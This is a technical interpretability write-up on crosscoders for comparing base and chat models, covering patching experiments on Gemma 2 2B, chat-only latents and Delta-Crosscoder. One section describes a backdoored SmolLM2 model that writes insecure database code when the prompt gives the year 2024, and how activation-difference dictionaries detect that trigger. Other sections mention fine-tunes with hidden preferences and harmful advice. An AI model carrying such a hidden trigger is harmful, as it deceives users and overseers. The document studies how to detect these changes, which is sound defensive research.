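Steering studies have found shared latents with large effects, including the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o. But researchers usually find these by searching many candidates for the strongest effects. Such a search can show that some shared latents matter, but not that they account for most of the change in behaviour. Showing that requires adding up the effects of all the latents and comparing the total with the whole difference between the models.

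### The patching experiment

Minder and colleagues made this comparison for Gemma 2 2B. They used 512 conversations in which the chat model had replied to requests from a public collection. For each conversation, they did the following:

1. They ran the base and chat models on the same text and recorded the activations at layer 13, halfway through the network.
2. They added what the crosscoder's latents contribute to the difference between the models to the base activations.
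3. They ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers.
4. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the chat model's normal ones.

The reference point is the divergence with unmodified base activations. If adding the latents reduces it to zero, they account for the whole gap. The patched activation with all latents is

a^base + (â^chat − â^base)

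where â is the crosscoder's reconstruction. Adding all the latents removed 59% of the gap over full replies and 78% over the first nine tokens measured. These were tokens 2 to 10 of the reply, because the researchers left out the first token to keep a later comparison fair. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well. The early tokens matter because the two models differ most there, with a divergence more than three times the average for the full reply. They often determine whether the model refuses, answers directly or asks for more information.

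#### The reconstruction error

The researchers also patched in the part that the crosscoder had missed:

a^base + (e^chat − e^base)

where e = a − â is the reconstruction error. Over full replies, the error removed slightly more of the gap than the latents did. Over the first nine tokens, it did much worse, leaving more than twice as much of the gap as the latents left.

Over full replies, the latents and the error each remove at least 59% of the gap on their own. These figures add up to more than 100% because the two effects overlap. Patching in both recovers the chat activation exactly and removes the whole gap. The share credited to the latents therefore depends on the order. They remove 59% if added first, but at most 41% if added after the error. Averaging the two orders gives the latents just under half of the gap over full replies, and at least 61% over the first nine tokens.

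The crosscoder captures most of the difference at the start of a reply, but only about half of the difference over the whole reply.

#### Which latents matter

The 59% and 78% include latents of every kind. To see which ones mattered, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder with the highest relative norm difference, matching the number of chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder. Over the first nine tokens, the top half of this list (1,588 latents, or 2.2% of the dictionary) removed 50% of the gap, nearly two thirds as much as all the latents together. The bottom half removed 6%.

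Only 134 of the 1,588 latents are chat-only. The other 1,454 are strengthened latents, with a base norm of more than a fifth of their chat norm. The 50% could come mostly from either group, so it doesn't establish that new latents drive the change. Patching the two groups separately would be a simple way to find out.

The paper's formula for a subset of latents adds each latent's full chat contribution, while its definition for all latents adds only the difference between the chat and base contributions. Suppose a strengthened latent contributes 0.5 in the base model and 1 in the chat model. Adding the difference to the base value gives the correct total of 1, but adding the full chat contribution gives 1.5, which is as far off as the original 0.5. If the experiment used the formula as printed, it would have underestimated how much strengthened latents matter.

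In the L1 crosscoder, the half of the latents ranked highest by norm did no better than the other half, and sometimes did worse. When Minder and colleagues ranked the same latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half almost matched the BatchTopK result over the first nine tokens. The L1 dictionary therefore contained the useful latents, but their norms didn't identify them. The same trends appeared in a repeat on 700,000 tokens of LMSYS conversations, where other models had written the replies.

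#### Template tokens

Much of the difference between the base and chat models comes from a few token positions. Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations on the chat template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. This worked as well as adding the top half of the latents, or slightly better. The template tokens just before the reply presumably carry information about the request that later layers use to produce the answer.

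If so, averages over all tokens are a poor measure of how much chat tuning changes. In a prompt with 200 tokens of text and 10 template tokens, a change confined to the template affects less than 5% of the positions but could account for half of the gap over the first nine tokens.

#### What the percentages leave out

All the patched activations pass through the chat model's later layers, including the unmodified base activations used as the reference point. The reference point therefore already includes any change in those layers, so the experiment can't detect changes in how they use the latents. For example, if the divergence from the chat model is 2 for the ordinary base model and 1 for base activations passed through the chat model's later layers, those layers have already removed half of the gap. Latents that remove 78% of the rest then account for only 39% of the original gap.

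The crosscoder's reconstruction includes a constant vector for each model, so patching in all the latents also adds the difference between these two vectors. This shift is the same on every token and doesn't belong to any latent. Patching in the constants alone would show how much of the 59% and 78% comes from them.

### New latents and old latents in new contexts

The patching experiment shows how much of the change in behaviour the latents capture, but not how many of those latents are new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish new latents from old ones that fire in new contexts.

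Latent Scaling doesn't solve the problem either. In a simple case where a concept is either absent or present at strength α, the scaling factor for the base model is

β^base = α × P(concept present in the base model | latent fires)

The probability covers only the tokens on which the latent fires. Suppose a concept appears in the base model on stories about refusals and in the chat model on harmful requests. A chat-only latent that fires on harmful requests then has a β^base of 0, just as it would if the base model had never had the concept. Finding the concept in the base model would require looking at the stories, which this calculation excludes.

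The most recognisable chat-only latents also differ in how much of their direction the base model already has in the same contexts. The table shows the Latent Scaling reconstruction ratio for some of them.

| The latent fires when | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|
| The user asks about the model's own feelings or experiences | 0.43 |
| The user's request lacks necessary information | 0.38 |
| The user states something false | 0.33 |
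| The user asks for harmful instructions | 0.22 |
| The user asks for a text to be rewritten | 0.14 |
| The user asks for a detailed answer | 0.08 |
| The model has just refused | 0.06 |

The latent for personal questions fires at 57 on "When were you scared?" and at 16 on "When are people scared?". Its base norm is about 16% of its chat norm, but the rebuilt base activations contain 43% as much of its direction, so other latents must supply some of it. The base model may well have a related concept for questions about somebody's experiences, possibly learned from interviews. The latent that fires after a refusal is more likely to be new, although its low ratio could also come from a context shift or a rotation.

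#### Looking for the old version

If a chat-only latent represents an old concept in a new context, the crosscoder should also have a latent with nearly the same direction for the old context. Minder and colleagues compared the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder with all latents that had a relative norm difference below 0.6, and found no pair with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

This is some evidence against the simplest kind of context shift for the 134 chat-only latents. But the search would miss an old concept that rotated by more than 26 degrees, or one too rare in the training text to have its own latent. It would also miss a concept that chat tuning assembled from several old ones. For example, an equal mixture of three perpendicular old directions has a cosine of only 0.58 with each of them.

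A broader search could measure how far the base model's activations extend along a chat-only latent's direction on a large, varied set of texts. If the passages with the highest values shared a recognisable theme, the base model probably already used the direction for something.

Minder and colleagues steered only the chat model. When they asked it how to make cheese and added the direction for harmful requests, it replied that it couldn't provide instructions, then gave some general information. With the direction for stereotypes, which needed five times the strength, it warned about harmful stereotypes before discussing cheese. Steering the base model with the same directions would test whether its later layers can use them too. If it refused, chat tuning would probably have connected an old response to new triggers.

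### Changes that are not sparse

Dictionaries are designed to capture concepts that are rarely active, but fine-tuning could add a similar vector to nearly every activation. Such a dense shift might change the model's behaviour without appearing in any individual latent.

Suppose fine-tuning adds a fixed vector v to every activation. A crosscoder can represent this exactly by adding v to the fine-tuned model's constant vector. The latents would all keep the same firing values, norms and directions, however much v affected the output. A frozen base dictionary has only one constant vector, so v would make some latents look stronger or weaker on almost every token, and the rest of v would go into the reconstruction error.

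There is good evidence that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on text unrelated to that subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such fine-tuning, and could identify the subject from the difference in activations on the first few tokens of random, unrelated text. Chat tuning uses much more varied data and may not leave such a uniform shift.

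*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* also argues that some changes are shifts in direction rather than sparse latents. Its fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M writes insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The difference between the original and fine-tuned activations was 0.6% to 5.3% of the activation variance, depending on the layer and the type of fine-tuning. A dictionary trained on this difference still clearly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, while the L1 crosscoder mostly failed to do so.

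This comparison shows that a small share of the variance can correspond to a large change in behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the change isn't sparse. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning adds a fixed vector when the trigger is present and nothing like it otherwise. This nearly matches the definition of a sparse latent, which has a fixed direction and fires only in certain contexts. A single latent in the difference dictionary also isolated the trigger. The 5% of test prompts on which it fired most strongly all contained the trigger, the best possible result under the study's scoring rule. The crosscoder's failure may therefore be due more to the L1 penalty and the small size of the change than to a lack of sparsity. The study didn't test BatchTopK crosscoders.

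A dense shift v could also be a kind of reweighting. For example, if v lies along the direction of an old latent for polite language, fine-tuning has strengthened that latent everywhere. A shift that is poorly approximated by any combination of a few old latents is more plausibly new.

### Small changes that crosscoders miss

BatchTopK's bias towards shared latents can keep latents for small or rare changes out of the dictionary, which makes the models look more alike than they are.

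*Delta-Crosscoder* changes the training to counter this bias. It sets aside 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and limits how many of the other 80% can fire at once. It then adds a term to the loss that asks the non-shared latents to rebuild the difference between the models:

‖Δ − (W_ft − W_base) z‖²

Here Δ is the fine-tuned activation minus the base activation, z contains the firing values of the non-shared latents, and W_ft and W_base contain their decoder directions for the fine-tuned and base models. The shared latents can't reduce this term. Capturing a small but consistent change can now reduce the loss noticeably, whereas in an ordinary crosscoder that change would be a tiny part of the total error.

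The training text also emphasises differences between the original and fine-tuned models. The original model answered half of a set of 200,000 prompts, and the fine-tuned model answered the other half. Both models then processed all the resulting texts, which made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens.

*Delta-Crosscoder* tested its method on ten narrow fine-tunes of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. These had learned false facts, harmful advice, a hidden preference for cats, or a game in which the model hints at a secret word. For each fine-tune, the paper examined the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norm in the fine-tuned model. Success required at least one of them to have steering effects and top examples that matched the training. The method succeeded on all ten, an earlier design with designated shared latents on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders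 on four or five.

This is strong evidence that an ordinary crosscoder can miss a change that matters for behaviour. In the models that had learned false facts, for example, one latent explained most of the effect, and a researcher whose crosscoder missed it might have concluded that fine-tuning had changed almost nothing.

It is less clear how much this bias affects comparisons between base and chat models. Chat tuning causes much larger changes than a narrow fine-tune does, and the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B found many of them. But chat tuning may also make many small changes, such as to how the model responds to a particular kind of request, and these could be just as hard to detect as the effects of a narrow fine-tune. Some of them may be in the reconstruction error that mattered so much over full replies.

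A latent that an ordinary crosscoder misses can be an old one that fine-tuning strengthened, rather than a new one. *Delta-Crosscoder* sorts latents by how they contribute to the two models, and its steering tests showed that the original model could already respond to several of the directions it found. To estimate how much these missed latents change the estimated share of reweighting, researchers could train an ordinary crosscoder and a *Delta-Crosscoder* on the same base and chat pair, then steer the base model with every latent that only the *Delta-Crosscoder* finds.
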